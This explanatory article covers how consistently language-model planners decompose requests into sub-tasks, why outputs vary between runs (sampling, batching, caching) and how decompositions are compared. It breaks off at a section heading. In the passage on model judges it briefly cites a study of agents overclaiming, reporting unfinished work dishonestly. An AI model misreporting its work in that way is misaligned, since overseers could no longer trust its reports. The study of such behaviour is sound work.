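# How consistently language models break a request into sub-tasks, and how that consistency is tested

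## What is intent decomposition, and what would make it reliable?

Intent decomposition is the step in which a language model (a program trained to produce text) breaks a broad request into smaller tasks that software, robots or other models can carry out. Many automated systems begin with this step.

In network engineering, *Intent-Based Networking* (Clemm, Ciavaglia and colleagues, 2022) defines an intent as a set of goals and outcomes that an operator declares without specifying how to achieve them. Keeping a customer's traffic off one vendor's equipment, even if service suffers, is an intent, but "Configure a given interface with an IP address" is not, because it names the action. Everyday requests to an assistant rarely fit this definition fully, but the same distinction applies, and the user states the result they want while leaving most of the procedure open.

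A decomposition is the set of sub-tasks that a model produces for an intent, together with any order and dependencies between them. A component called the planner writes the decomposition, and another called the executor carries it out. A sub-task is different from an action, since the executor may need one calendar search or four to complete the sub-task "find the meeting". Language models that act through software tools are called agents. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025), a survey of errors in agents, distinguishes planners that fix all the sub-tasks in advance from planners that write each one based on the result of the last.

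### How a planner hands work to an executor

Feng, Bijoy and colleagues (2026), in *Break It Down, Pass It On*, ran a step-by-step assistant on office tasks involving email, calendars, spreadsheets and documents. Its planner reads the goal and a running summary of progress, then proposes the next sub-task. The executor works on that sub-task alone, and a summarizer condenses what happened for the next cycle. Details can get lost between the planner and the executor, so Feng and colleagues instruct the planner to copy every name, quantity and time window into the sub-task, as if the executor had no other information. In their example, the task is to schedule a meeting with the marketing team between 2 and 4pm, and a planner that wrote "schedule the meeting with whoever is available" would lose both constraints. The executor does receive the original task as background, but it is told to work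 only on the stated sub-task, so it may well not recover a constraint that the planner drops.

In mobile networks, numerical software rather than a language model can carry out the sub-tasks. Demirel, Wang and Soldati (2026), in *Agentic AI for Intent Management and Control in Autonomous Communication Networks*, describe an operator who asks a network to "maximize user coverage while minimizing energy consumption". Adjusting the tilt of antennas can improve coverage, and switching off some radio carriers saves energy. In their design, a language model identifies which network functions are relevant to a request and, if the request can't go directly to one function, splits it into smaller intents for several. Each intent is sent as a template with separate blocks for objectives, constraints and requirements. Numerical software then tunes the network to fit, making some decisions in under a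 millisecond, while the language model revisits the matter on a scale of seconds to hours. A single interpretation of the operator's request can therefore govern a very large number of control decisions.

In robotics, *OSDAG* (Canh, Viet and colleagues, 2026) usually calls the language model only once, at the start. For each sub-task, the model must return the assigned robot, the action, the object, the destination and a list of the sub-tasks that have to finish first. An ordinary program checks that each robot can reach its object and perform its action, rejects circular dependencies, and dispatches each sub-task once its prerequisites are complete and its robot is free. Sub-tasks that do not depend on each other can run in parallel. When Canh and colleagues had the model leave out the dependencies, all five test tasks failed because robots reached for the same object or acted too early.

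### One request, three runs

Suppose a user tells an office assistant: "Move Friday's project review to next week and tell everyone who was coming." The work comes to five sub-tasks:

- F: find the event
- L: list the attendees
- S: find a free slot in the user's own calendar
- M: move the event
- N: notify the attendees

Some of these need the results of others. L and S both need F, since the assistant has to know which event it is dealing with and how long it lasts. M needs the slot that S finds. N needs the names from L and the new time from M. But L and S do not need each other, because S looks only at the user's own calendar. (If the slot had to suit all the attendees, S would depend on L and the example would change.)

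A run is one independent execution of the same model on the same input with the same settings. One setting, temperature, controls how randomly the model picks each word or part of a word. Three runs on this request might give the following.

| Step | Run A | Run B | Run C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | F: Find Friday's project review | F: Look up the review meeting on Friday | F: Find Friday's project review |
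| 2 | L: List its attendees | S: Pick an open time next week in the user's calendar | S: Find a free slot next week in the user's calendar |
| 3 | S: Find a free slot next week in the user's calendar | L: Get the names of everyone attending | M: Move the review to that slot |
| 4 | M: Move the review to that slot | M: Reschedule the meeting to the open time | |
| 5 | N: Notify the attendees of the new time | N: Message those people with the new time | |

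Run B uses different words and swaps L and S, but the swap is harmless because neither depends on the other. *Prism* (Liao, Liao and Zhao, 2026) uses the same idea to decide which questions to ask a user. It sorts the elements of a request into layers, so that elements within a layer are independent and prerequisites are in earlier layers. For example, the destination of a trip comes before its activities. In the project review, L and S would share a layer.

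Run C, by contrast, moves the meeting but tells nobody, so it does only half of what the user asked for. Some calendar programs automatically email the attendees when an event moves, and with one of those Run C might be enough, but this example assumes a program that doesn't.

The request is invented, but researchers test agents on very similar ones. The task list in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) includes checking a day's calendar for conflicts and emailing everyone affected.

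### Four kinds of sameness

Whether runs A and B are "the same" depends on what one compares. The strictest comparison, exact match, requires two outputs to agree character for character, and A and B fail it almost at once. How much this matters depends on the executor. In the robot system of Canh and colleagues, the executor is a program that reads labeled fields, so if the field values match, other differences in the text cannot change what the robots do. The household-robot planner *HELP* (2025) uses a second language model as its executor. That model receives each sub-task as a plain sentence and breaks it down again into robot actions, so a change in wording could change the robot's behavior.

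Content consistency is looser. Two decompositions have it if they specify the same things, whatever their wording. By that standard, A and B agree, but C lacks L and N. Content includes a step's arguments, the values that fill it in, such as a date or a recipient. If run B had looked for a time "the week after next", it would have had the same five steps as A but different content. Comparing content requires first deciding which wordings are equivalent. Liao and colleagues do this when they merge "Plan a trip" and "Travel planning" under one standard label, a simple canonical form.

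Structural consistency concerns which steps occur and how they are ordered or linked. A and B differ in structure when compared as lists, position by position, but match when only their dependencies are compared. Order can also matter for actions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that adds input validation to a login form. On one run it may start with the part that users see, on another with the server or the tests. Taking the same types of action in a different order complicates code review and undoing changes, even when the final code is right.

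The level of detail further complicates the comparison, because it is partly the designer's choice. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026), the prompts for a bug-fixing agent set a maximum depth and instruct the planner to stop splitting once a piece of work is a single tool call. "Find and read the relevant function" is still too coarse under that rule, since finding and reading take one call each. A planner for the project review might just as reasonably write "tell the attendees the new time" as one sub-task covering both L and N. Its list would be shorter than run A's, with nothing missing.

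The last kind of sameness is sameness of effect, where executing the two decompositions leaves the world in the same state. *WorkBench Revisited* (Styles and Miller, 2026) grades workplace agents on this basis. It compares the final contents of a simulated calendar, inbox and three other databases with the right answer, and ignores the steps the agent took. One could compare two runs in the same way. The method works well for M and N, which change something, but F, L and S only look things up, so it would not detect that a run had listed the attendees three times. Somebody also has to decide what counts as the same state. An earlier version of the benchmark marked down agents that had drawn the right chart, because the end date in the file name was one day later than in the answer key.

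The same text can produce different effects. S leaves the choice of slot open, so the executor might book Tuesday morning on one run and Thursday afternoon on another, and the calendar itself may change between runs. A and B, though worded differently, would have the same effect if their executors happened to choose the same slot and send equivalent messages.

### Consistency, correctness and robustness

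Consistency is agreement between runs, while correctness is whether carrying out the decomposition achieves the intent. A planner can have either without the other. For example, suppose the user said "everyone who was coming" to mean the people who had accepted the invitation. A planner that lists every invitee, including those who declined, on each of a hundred runs is consistent but incorrect.

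Lin and colleagues name three faults in the sub-tasks that agents write: omission, redundancy and disorder. Run C is a case of omission. Someone who knows what the user wanted can spot any of these faults in a single decomposition. But if the planner wrote C every time, comparing its runs with one another would not reveal the missing notification.

A model's output can fit the required format and still be wrong. In *From Intents to Actions*, Demirel, Soldati and Wang (2026) had a small language model translate network intents into templates. Before fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task), its output fit the format 100 percent of the time, but the content was fully right only 11.3 percent of the time. Fine-tuning raised the content figure to 98 percent, but an automatic format check would have passed the model both before and after.

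Rabanser and colleagues distinguish consistency from robustness. A system is consistent if it behaves the same way under identical conditions, and robust if it keeps working when conditions change, for instance when one user writes "cancel my subscription" and another writes "end my plan". They treat both as independent of raw capability, and test consistency with repeated runs of the same instruction and robustness with paraphrases. If a tester rewords the project-review request and the planner omits N, the new wording may be the cause, or the planner may sometimes omit N under any wording. To tell which, the tester needs a baseline from repeated runs of identical text, which show how often the planner omits N without any rewording.

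Classical engineering defines reliability as the probability that a system will do its job without failing, over a set length of time and in stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues are reluctant to apply that definition directly to agents, because the field has not agreed on what counts as a failure or on what range of requests an agent will meet. The definition is easier to apply to a single, well-understood intent. A planner would be reliable on the project review if, in nearly all runs, its plan covered the same five things, with the right arguments and with dependencies that the executor can follow to the intended result. It could vary its wording, merge L with N, or put S before L, as long as the executor can handle the change.

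### Why a single successful run cannot show reliability

Measuring consistency requires comparing outputs, so a single run of the planner is not enough. One successful run shows that the planner can decompose the request correctly, but very little about how often it does, since even a planner that is right in only 5 percent of runs could pass a single test.

Suppose the planner writes something like run A on nine requests out of ten and something like run C on the tenth. A developer who tries it once will most likely get a good decomposition and conclude that it works. Rabanser and colleagues describe a similar case, in which an airline agent approves a refund on three of five identical attempts and denies it on the other two. Any one attempt would look like a settled policy. Canh and colleagues found the same pattern in a real system. One task required a robot to open a drawer before putting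 things away, and planning succeeded in eight of ten trials, so someone who watched only a successful trial would not have known that planning sometimes failed.

A benchmark score from one pass over many tasks doesn't show how consistently an agent succeeds on each task. A score of 60 percent could come from an agent that always succeeds on the same 60 percent of tasks, or from one that has a 60 percent chance on every task. Rabanser and colleagues consider the first kind of agent far more manageable, because an operator can find the tasks it fails and put guardrails around them. A tester has to run the same tasks again to tell the two apart.

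## Why does the same request produce different sub-tasks?

A language model writes its list of sub-tasks one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. Two runs on the same request can therefore begin with the same words, differ at a single token, and end up with different sub-tasks.

### Sampling

At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If token *i* has score *z<sub>i</sub>* and the temperature is *T*, its probability is

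$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A small *T* widens the gaps between scores, so the top token gets most of the probability, while a large *T* narrows them. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities.

In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) consider a customer-support agent that receives a refund request. To keep the example small, they allow only four possible first actions and treat each as a single token.

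| First action | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 2.5 | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
| Escalate the case | 1.35 | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
| Ask for clarification | 1.0 | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
| Deny the request | −1.0 | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

The chance that two independent runs start with the same action is 76 percent at a temperature of 0.5, 47 percent at 1 and 32 percent at 2. Each figure is the sum of the squared probabilities in the column for that temperature. The first choice also affects the rest of the plan, since an agent that has just written "escalate the case" is less likely to check the order itself next.

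Another common setting, top_p, limits the draw to the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. With a temperature of 1 and top_p at 0.8, only the first two actions in the table would remain, because their probabilities add up to 0.839.

Sampling can in principle be repeated exactly. The random numbers it uses come from an algorithm that produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same value, called a seed. In the refund example at temperature 1, a number below 0.637 selects the lookup, and a number between 0.637 and 0.839 selects escalation. Two runs with the same seed get the same number and so the same action, provided that the probabilities are also the same. On a shared server, the probabilities often differ very slightly between runs.

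### Why temperature zero still leaves variation

At a temperature of zero, the formula would divide by zero, so most software picks the highest-scoring token instead. The output of hosted models still varies between runs, even though this method involves no random draw.

Computers store these scores with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of addition can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1230, 1, 4 and 4. If it adds them from left to right, it rounds 1231 to 1230, then 1234 to 1230 twice, and the total is 1230. If it adds them in pairs, it gets 1230 and 8, and rounds their sum, 1238, to 1240. Real hardware keeps more digits, so the discrepancies are much smaller, but they arise in the same way.

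The order of addition can depend on how busy the server is. To save time, a server runs several users' requests through the model together, as a batch. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with rows of four numbers and two processing units. When there is only one row, the software splits it, and each unit adds one pair. When there are four rows, each unit takes whole rows and adds them from left to right. A user's numbers are the same in both cases, but their sum may change because other people's requests arrived at the same time.

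*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post from Thinking Machines Lab, argues that the same request produces different outputs mainly because the server is also handling other users' requests, which vary. Given the same set of requests, the server would produce the same outputs. A common explanation had been that parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order and add their results as they arrive. The post argues that this is not the main cause, because the calculation that produces a token normally has no step that adds results in order of arrival. Repeating one matrix multiplication a thousand times on a graphics processor also gave exactly the same result each time.

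*Recency Is the Wrong Axis* (2026) reports an exception in which rerunning an identical calculation on one type of NVIDIA system gave an exact match at only 30 percent of positions. A single software library caused the mismatches, and the reruns became identical once the experimenters disabled it.

Differences this small matter only when two tokens are nearly tied. In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) imagine a recipe in which the next word is "eggs" with probability 0.500 or "butter" with probability 0.499. A tiny change in the arithmetic puts "butter" ahead. In the project-review request, a planner that has just found the event might be nearly tied between listing the attendees and looking for a free slot. A flip there would be harmless, but a flip between writing "notify the attendees" and ending the list could leave out a necessary sub-task.

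Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect by asking a large Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The count treats any difference within 1,000 tokens as a different answer, so it is weak evidence of how often the content changed. For example, both birthplaces are correct.

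Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) saw the same pattern in *LLM-42* when they ran 350 requests one at a time and then again on a busy server. The two outputs for each request typically matched for hundreds of tokens, but a second mismatch usually followed the first almost immediately. A five-line plan may well end before any mismatch occurs, but one is more likely if the planner writes a long chain of reasoning first.

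Caching can also change an agent's output. An agent sends its whole record back to the model at every step, and servers save time by reusing stored calculations for the part they have already processed. This reuse can also change the order of addition. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) isolates this effect by sending requests one at a time at temperature zero, so that batching could not vary. Without reuse, the outputs for 80 tool-use tasks repeated exactly in all ten configurations. With reuse, a small Qwen model's output differed from its output without reuse in 37.4 percent of tasks, and in 82.5 percent when the model's weights (its learned numbers) were compressed from 16 bits each to about 4.

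Those two figures compare different ways of computing the same request, so they don't quite match what a user would see. Rerunning the workload with the cache at its default settings changed the compressed model's output in 20.0 to 28.7 percent of tasks, across five random task orders.

### How much temperature matters in practice

*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) varied the temperature as part of a larger study of whether agreement between runs predicts correct answers. Four models each answered 20 questions that required combining facts from several passages, with five runs per question at each temperature. The agents could search for documents, retrieve one, or submit an answer. Mehta counted the distinct action sequences, so the results describe what the agents did, not sub-tasks they wrote down. A score of 1.0 means all five runs followed the same sequence on every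 question, and 5.0 would mean all five runs differed on every question.

| Model | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.3 | Temperature 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.3 | 2.1 | 3.3 |

In this small sample, setting the temperature to zero removed all the variation for Claude and Gemini, but a good deal remained for Llama. The tools searched a fixed set of documents, so the remaining differences must have come from the model or the service running it, though it isn't possible to tell which from this experiment. Llama also varied slightly less at 0.3 than at 0, which is probably noise. On these questions, lowering the temperature made the results more repeatable but changed accuracy by no more than two percentage points for any model.

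### Settings and routing that users cannot see

The Gemini row comes from runs with corrected sampling settings. At first, with the temperature at 0.7, Gemini produced identical action sequences in more than 99 percent of runs. Mehta found that the service did not fully apply the temperature unless top_p was also set below 1. With top_p at 0.95, the same model averaged 3.2 distinct sequences over ten runs in the main study, so its earlier consistency came from the temperature not being fully applied. GPT-5's nearly flat row might have a similar explanation, but the data are not enough to tell.

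Providers can also replace a model without changing its name. Joshi and colleagues note that OpenAI lets users set a seed and returns a "system fingerprint" to help them track such changes, but promises only "mostly consistent" output. If the fingerprint differs between two runs, the runs used different systems.

Even with an unchanged model, a service may route two identical requests to machines with different hardware, software or number formats. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports identical results when all three were fixed, but major updates to the low-level software shifted the model's internal values by 1 to 5 percent. *Same Request, Different Answer* cites an earlier comparison in which changing only the software that ran the model moved benchmark scores by as much as 16.6 points.

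*Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (Khurana, 2026) tested a system that plans a data-processing job, then writes and runs the code. The system answered 100 database questions three times with each of three models, at temperature zero and with fixed seeds where the provider allowed them. It succeeded in some runs and failed in others on 7 percent of questions with Claude Sonnet 4.5, 21 percent with GPT-4o and 22 percent with DeepSeek-3.2. Khurana attributes this to compression, batching and load balancing by the providers, but did not test them separately. Success also depended on coding and retries, so the plans may have varied more or less often than the outcomes did.

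Sometimes the model receives different input even though the user typed the same sentence. The application may add retrieved documents, stored memories or a list of available tools to the request, and any of these may have changed between runs. Hydari and Iqbal recommend recording the full text that the model receives, which would let a tester find these cases.

### Requests with more than one good decomposition

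In the project-review request, the assistant has to find the slot before it moves the meeting, but it can list the attendees before, between or after those two steps, which allows three orders. "Everyone who was coming" has two readings, so there are six defensible plans before the planner decides whether to merge any steps.

Different interpretations of a request can be easy to miss in the text. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of two database filters, one selecting records marked "active" and the other also including those marked "pending". If a user asked for "current customers", either filter might be reasonable, but they would return different sets of customers. Khurana makes a similar point about data requests in ordinary language, where the planner has to infer what the user left out.

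An open-ended request can spread a model's probability over several continuations, which gives sampling more real alternatives to choose from and makes near-ties more likely. This would explain why, with the same settings, a planner might be very consistent on "delete the 3pm meeting" and much less consistent on "sort out my week". The request alone does not cause the variation, because a model with fixed arithmetic and no random sampling would pick the same plan every time.

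### What a deterministic server removes

Thinking Machines Lab proposed a fix, which is to add numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch. With that change, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. In a separate test with a smaller model, the change raised the time to produce 1,000 short responses from 26 seconds to 42. The popular serving programs vLLM and SGLang have since adopted the approach. Gond and colleagues found that the fix cut SGLang's output speed by up to 56 percent, partly because a single request that needs determinism slows every other request in its batch.

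Newer deterministic servers lose less speed, so slowness is a weaker reason to avoid them than it was in 2025. Gond and colleagues generate text at full speed, recheck it in blocks of fixed size, and redo whatever doesn't match. Zhao and colleagues process each prompt alone and then pad every batch to a constant size, which gave 15 to 324 percent more throughput than the fixed-order method. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes fixed-order arithmetic built into the model's own software with minimal overhead, and *Detent* (November 2026) reports nearly normal speed.

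Zhao and colleagues state that their system guarantees the same tokens for the same prompt and seed, whatever other requests are running and in whatever order they arrive. The guarantee covers random sampling as well as temperature zero, but not different hardware, software versions or number formats. A deterministic server therefore removes the effect of batching, and a fixed seed removes the effect of sampling. Caching is less certain, because SGLang's deterministic mode supports the reuse of stored calculations on only two of its three attention backends. Model updates, routing to a different kind of machine, and changes in the text that the application adds can still produce a different decomposition.

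Determinism also leaves the request open to different breakdowns. Joshi and colleagues object to making it the default partly because a single repeatable output hides the other things a model might have written. On a deterministic server with a fixed seed, the planner that fails to notify the attendees in one run out of ten would fail either every time or never, and a hundred identical runs would not reveal the other outcome. Changing the date or rewording one phrase in the prompt might reveal it.

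## How can sub-tasks be compared by content instead of wording?

All three pairs of runs on the project-review request fail an exact-match test, including A and B, which differ only in wording and a harmless swap. The planner therefore scores 0 out of 3, as it would if its three plans had nothing in common.

Exact match can be even more misleading when applied to single sub-tasks. Run B includes all five of run A's sub-tasks but words each one differently. Run C repeats three of them word for word but leaves out telling the attendees. By exact match, run C is still closer to run A than run B is.

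Testers compare sub-tasks using looser methods that tolerate rewording. The looser the method, the more harmless differences it filters out, but the more likely testers are to miss a difference that matters.

### Normalized text and parsed fields

The smallest change to exact matching is to clean up both texts first. Software typically converts them to lower case, removes punctuation and numbering, and then checks whether the results are identical. "1. Notify the attendees." now matches "notify the attendees", but "Find Friday's project review" still doesn't match "Look up the review meeting on Friday". Cleaning can also erase a real difference, since removing punctuation turns "1.5 hours" into "15 hours".

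Strict matching like this gives a lower bound on consistency. In *Two Failures of Self-Consistency in the Multi-Step Reasoning of LLMs*, Chen, Phang and colleagues (2023) asked models to pick out their own earlier completions from a multiple-choice list, and accepted only the correct letter, in upper or lower case. They point out that a model whose completion was "notable figures whose" would have failed if it had answered "notable people whose" instead of giving the letter.

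A tester can go further by using a parser to extract particular values and comparing only those. The robot planner of Canh and colleagues already returns its sub-tasks as labeled fields, so a tester could compare two runs field by field. This works well when the fields use a fixed vocabulary. Otherwise, one run might give the recipient as "attendees" and another as "everyone invited", and the comparison would again depend on wording. Parsers also make mistakes. One that takes the first date in "Move the review from June 5 to June 12" would record the old date, so it would treat moves to June 12 and June 13 as the same sub-task.

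### How much the choice of comparison matters

Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, compared how often models repeat the same text with how often they repeat the same answer. They ran five models ten times each on eight multiple-choice tasks, with the temperature at zero and a fixed seed. They measured raw agreement, the share of questions on which all ten outputs were identical strings, and parsed agreement, the share on which all ten chose the same option, whether or not it was correct. For example, "The answer is a)" and "a) is the answer" count as the same under parsed agreement but not under raw agreement.

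The table averages their results over the eight tasks, using the runs in which the prompt included a few worked examples.

| Model | Raw agreement | Parsed agreement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52% | 84% |
| GPT-4o | 17% | 81% |
| Llama 3 8B | 43% | 77% |
| Llama 3 70B | 23% | 76% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 16% | 49% |
| All five | 30% | 73% |

On two tasks, GPT-4o's ten texts for a question were never all identical, so raw agreement was zero for both. That figure could not show whether the model was rewording its answer or changing it. The model chose the same option all ten times on 95 percent of questions in a task about humorous edits of band and movie names, but on only 50 percent of college mathematics questions.

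These percentages don't carry over directly to sub-tasks. Each question had between two and ten options, so the parsed answers could differ in only a few ways, whereas a planner can write almost anything. Atil and colleagues also found that longer outputs agreed less on both measures, and a plan is usually longer than a multiple-choice answer. They caution that much of their answer extraction was hard-coded.

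The models also all date from 2024 or earlier. The closest newer test is in *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026), which ran 500 question-text pairs 50 times each. About 1 to 7 percent of outputs varied under exact match, but more than 99 percent agreed when a language model judged which outputs were equivalent. That looks far more stable than the older results, though part of the difference comes from how agreement is counted. If each output had an independent 5 percent chance of departing from the usual text, all ten runs would match on only about 60 percent of questions.

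The older experiment can no longer be repeated exactly on some models. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports that OpenAI's reasoning models do not support a temperature setting, and that DeepSeek's reasoning model accepts one but ignores it. The paper also describes two runs of the same problem on DeepSeek's R1, which gave the same correct value both times but with different working. Two runs prove little, but the pattern matches the one in the table.

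### Embedding similarity

An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, called a vector, in such a way that texts with similar meanings tend to point in similar directions. The usual measure of closeness between two vectors *u* and *v* is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

A cosine similarity of 1 means the two vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles. The tester picks a threshold and counts two sub-tasks as the same if their similarity is above it. The method takes little compute and can match synonyms such as "Find" and "Look up".

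Comparing vectors can miss a reversed instruction, because a small change in wording can reverse the meaning while barely changing the vector. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) examined a check in a working agent system that was meant to flag rewritten instructions whose meaning had changed. Changing "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" left the similarity at 0.96, and the check raised an alarm only below 0.60. It missed all 56 altered instructions in the test.

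A higher threshold would not have fixed the check, because altered instructions and faithful rewrites scored in almost the same range. The altered instructions scored between 0.83 and nearly 1.00, and 15 faithful rewrites scored between 0.87 and 0.99. The ranges overlap because people usually reverse an instruction by changing a word or two, but restate it by replacing most of the words. The check did worst on changed quantities and on "must" weakened to "should", where the altered versions nearly always scored closer to the original than faithful rewrites did. On negations, it was close to guessing. In the project review, "book a slot of 30 minutes" and "book a slot of 90 minutes" could therefore easily pass as one sub-task.

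Frias tested only one deployed system, with small sets of examples labeled by a single annotator. But *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives a similar case with a different embedding model. Two long sentences about research grants, identical except for the words "very well", had a similarity of 0.96. Negating one of them raised their similarity to 0.98.

Some embedding models distinguish paraphrases from reversals better than others. When Frias compared paraphrases and reversals that shared equally many words with the original, the best two models scored a random paraphrase above a random reversal 79 to 90 percent of the time. But the failing check still did no better than chance when it used one of those models, because the amount of shared wording isn't matched in real rewrites.

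The threshold is partly arbitrary. Thresholds in the software that Frias inspected ranged from 0.30 to 0.95. Two widely used programming libraries default to 0.80 for deciding whether an answer is correct and 0.95 for deciding whether a document is redundant. A threshold that suits one embedding model or kind of text may be useless for another.

The scale of a similarity score can also mislead. Dalla Pria, Nelson and Ivanek (2026), in *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash*, put 15 questions about bird flu to each model 30 times and reported average similarities of 0.93 to 0.97. They had rescaled cosine similarity from its usual range of −1 to 1 to a range of 0 to 1, so a cosine of 0 became a score of 0.5. Without rescaling, the averages would be 0.86 to 0.94. Answers to the same question also share a topic and much of its vocabulary, so they would score fairly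 high even if they disagreed. Testers therefore need a baseline to interpret these scores, such as the similarity between plans known to differ in one important step.

Unexpectedly, GPT-5 also scored higher on reworded questions than on identical ones. This is probably because Dalla Pria and colleagues averaged the 30 answers to each rewording before comparing them, which cancels much of the variation between runs.

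### Two-way entailment and semantic entropy

One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, count two answers as equivalent if each entails the other in the context of the question. A small classifier model labels each direction of the pair as entailment, contradiction or neutral. The software then compares each answer in turn with one member of every existing group. The answer joins a group if entailment holds both ways, and starts a new group if it matches none.

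The result is a set of groups, or clusters, each standing for one meaning. Semantic entropy measures how widely the answers spread over them:

$$H = -\sum_{c} p(c)\,\log p(c)$$

Here *p(c)* is the probability that an answer falls in cluster *c*. Kuhn and colleagues calculate it from the model's token probabilities. These are unavailable for many hosted models, so *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) also gives a version in which *p(c)* is the share of runs in the cluster.

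Suppose a model is asked for the capital of France and answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. Treating the three as different answers gives an entropy of 0.94, while merging the two that mean Paris gives 0.33. For the project review, A and B form one cluster and C another, so the entropy is 0.64, compared with 1.10 if every wording counted separately. The largest possible value grows with the number of runs *k*, and *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) divides by log *k* to put the result between 0 and 1. On that scale, the two project review figures are 0.58 and 1.

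The share-based version tends to come out too low when there are few runs, because rare meanings may not have appeared yet. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) confirmed this for typical sample sizes and corrected for it with a method ecologists use to estimate how many species a survey has missed.

Entailment works fairly well on short answers. Kuhn and colleagues labeled 300 answers by hand and found that their classifier was right on 92.7 percent for one set of questions and 95.5 percent for another. McCabe and colleagues checked several clustering methods against a person's groupings. On questions where the answers had more than one meaning, entailment agreed with the person on 84 to 85 percent of pairs. Clustering by embeddings agreed on 82 percent with a tight limit on the distance between neighbors, but on only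 66 percent with a looser one. Embeddings were nearly as good as entailment with the tighter limit, but a tester without human labels would not have known which limit to choose.

Two-way entailment typically errs by splitting answers that differ only in detail. In one test by Farquhar and colleagues, some answers gave the launch date of a television service as "1998" and others as "1 October 1998". The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the method put them in separate clusters and reported uncertainty where there was probably none. *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (2024) describes the same failure when one of two correct answers about mammals adds "like humans and dogs". Sub-tasks will often cause this error too. For example, "email the attendees the new time" entails "notify the attendees of the new time", but one can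 notify people without emailing them.

A classifier can also fail on unfamiliar text. Frias tried one as a replacement for the failing similarity check, and its score dropped from 0.83 on the original examples to 0.53, close to chance, on examples written separately.

The method needs some adaptation for plans. Entailment holds between statements, and sub-tasks are instructions, so a tester might first turn "notify the attendees" into "the assistant notifies the attendees". The classifier's input should also include the rest of the plan, because Run B's last step, "Message those people with the new time", makes sense only together with the step that found the people. Comparing whole plans as single texts is too coarse, since one missing step would put a plan in a new cluster even if all the other steps matched. Farquhar and colleagues faced a similar problem with biographies, where one version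 might begin with family and another with career, so they split each text into separate claims and tested those. Plans are easier to split because they are already lists.

### A language model as judge

A tester can instead ask a language model whether two sub-tasks are equivalent. Unlike a fixed threshold, the model can consider the whole plan and apply the tester's own definition of equivalence, which determines how strict the comparison is.

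- *DRACULA* (2026) gives its judge two research plans and asks for pairs of steps that would lead to exactly the same answer if someone followed them.
- *Chain-in-Tree* (2025) also accepts a pair if one step is a specific case of the other. By that rule, emailing the attendees would match notifying them.
- *From Intent to Execution* (2026) uses a judge to compare a plan with a reference, position by position, and requires every step to agree in meaning and order for a full match. Plans for everyday tasks achieved a full match 65 percent of the time, while the average share of matching steps was 0.805.

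Definitions can be unclear even with examples. One example in the *DRACULA* prompt, about research on how models answer questions at length, treats a step that includes papers on test suites and datasets as equivalent to a step that includes "only" evaluation resources. The word "only" arguably excludes other material, and an executor might leave that material out.

Judges also vary between runs. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models choose the better of two good answers, 50 times for each of 29 questions. On average, 13.6 percent of verdicts differed from that judge's majority verdict, and it took 11 votes to match the 50-vote majority with 95 percent probability. This was a hard test because the answers were deliberately close in quality and their order was shuffled between trials.

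Setting the temperature to zero makes a model judge more consistent, but some verdicts still change between runs. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, held the model version fixed and repeated each judgment ten times. On one benchmark, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13 percent of its verdicts and Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed between 5 and 10 percent. A newer judge, Claude Opus 4.8, was also mostly consistent in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), where it classified how honestly agents had reported unfinished work. It judged each of 774 cases eight times and gave the same verdict every time in 91.1 percent of them. A single verdict matched the majority 97.7 percent of the time.

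None of these three experiments tested judgments of whether two sub-tasks were equivalent, so the rates for that question may be higher or lower. Even a small error rate adds up over a plan. If a judge wrongly separates an equivalent pair 5 percent of the time, and its errors are independent, it will find at least one false difference in 23 percent of comparisons between equivalent five-step plans. A tester can estimate random errors by giving the judge the same pairs several times, but needs a sample of pairs labeled by people to find mistakes the judge makes every time.

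### Pairing sub-tasks and measuring overlap

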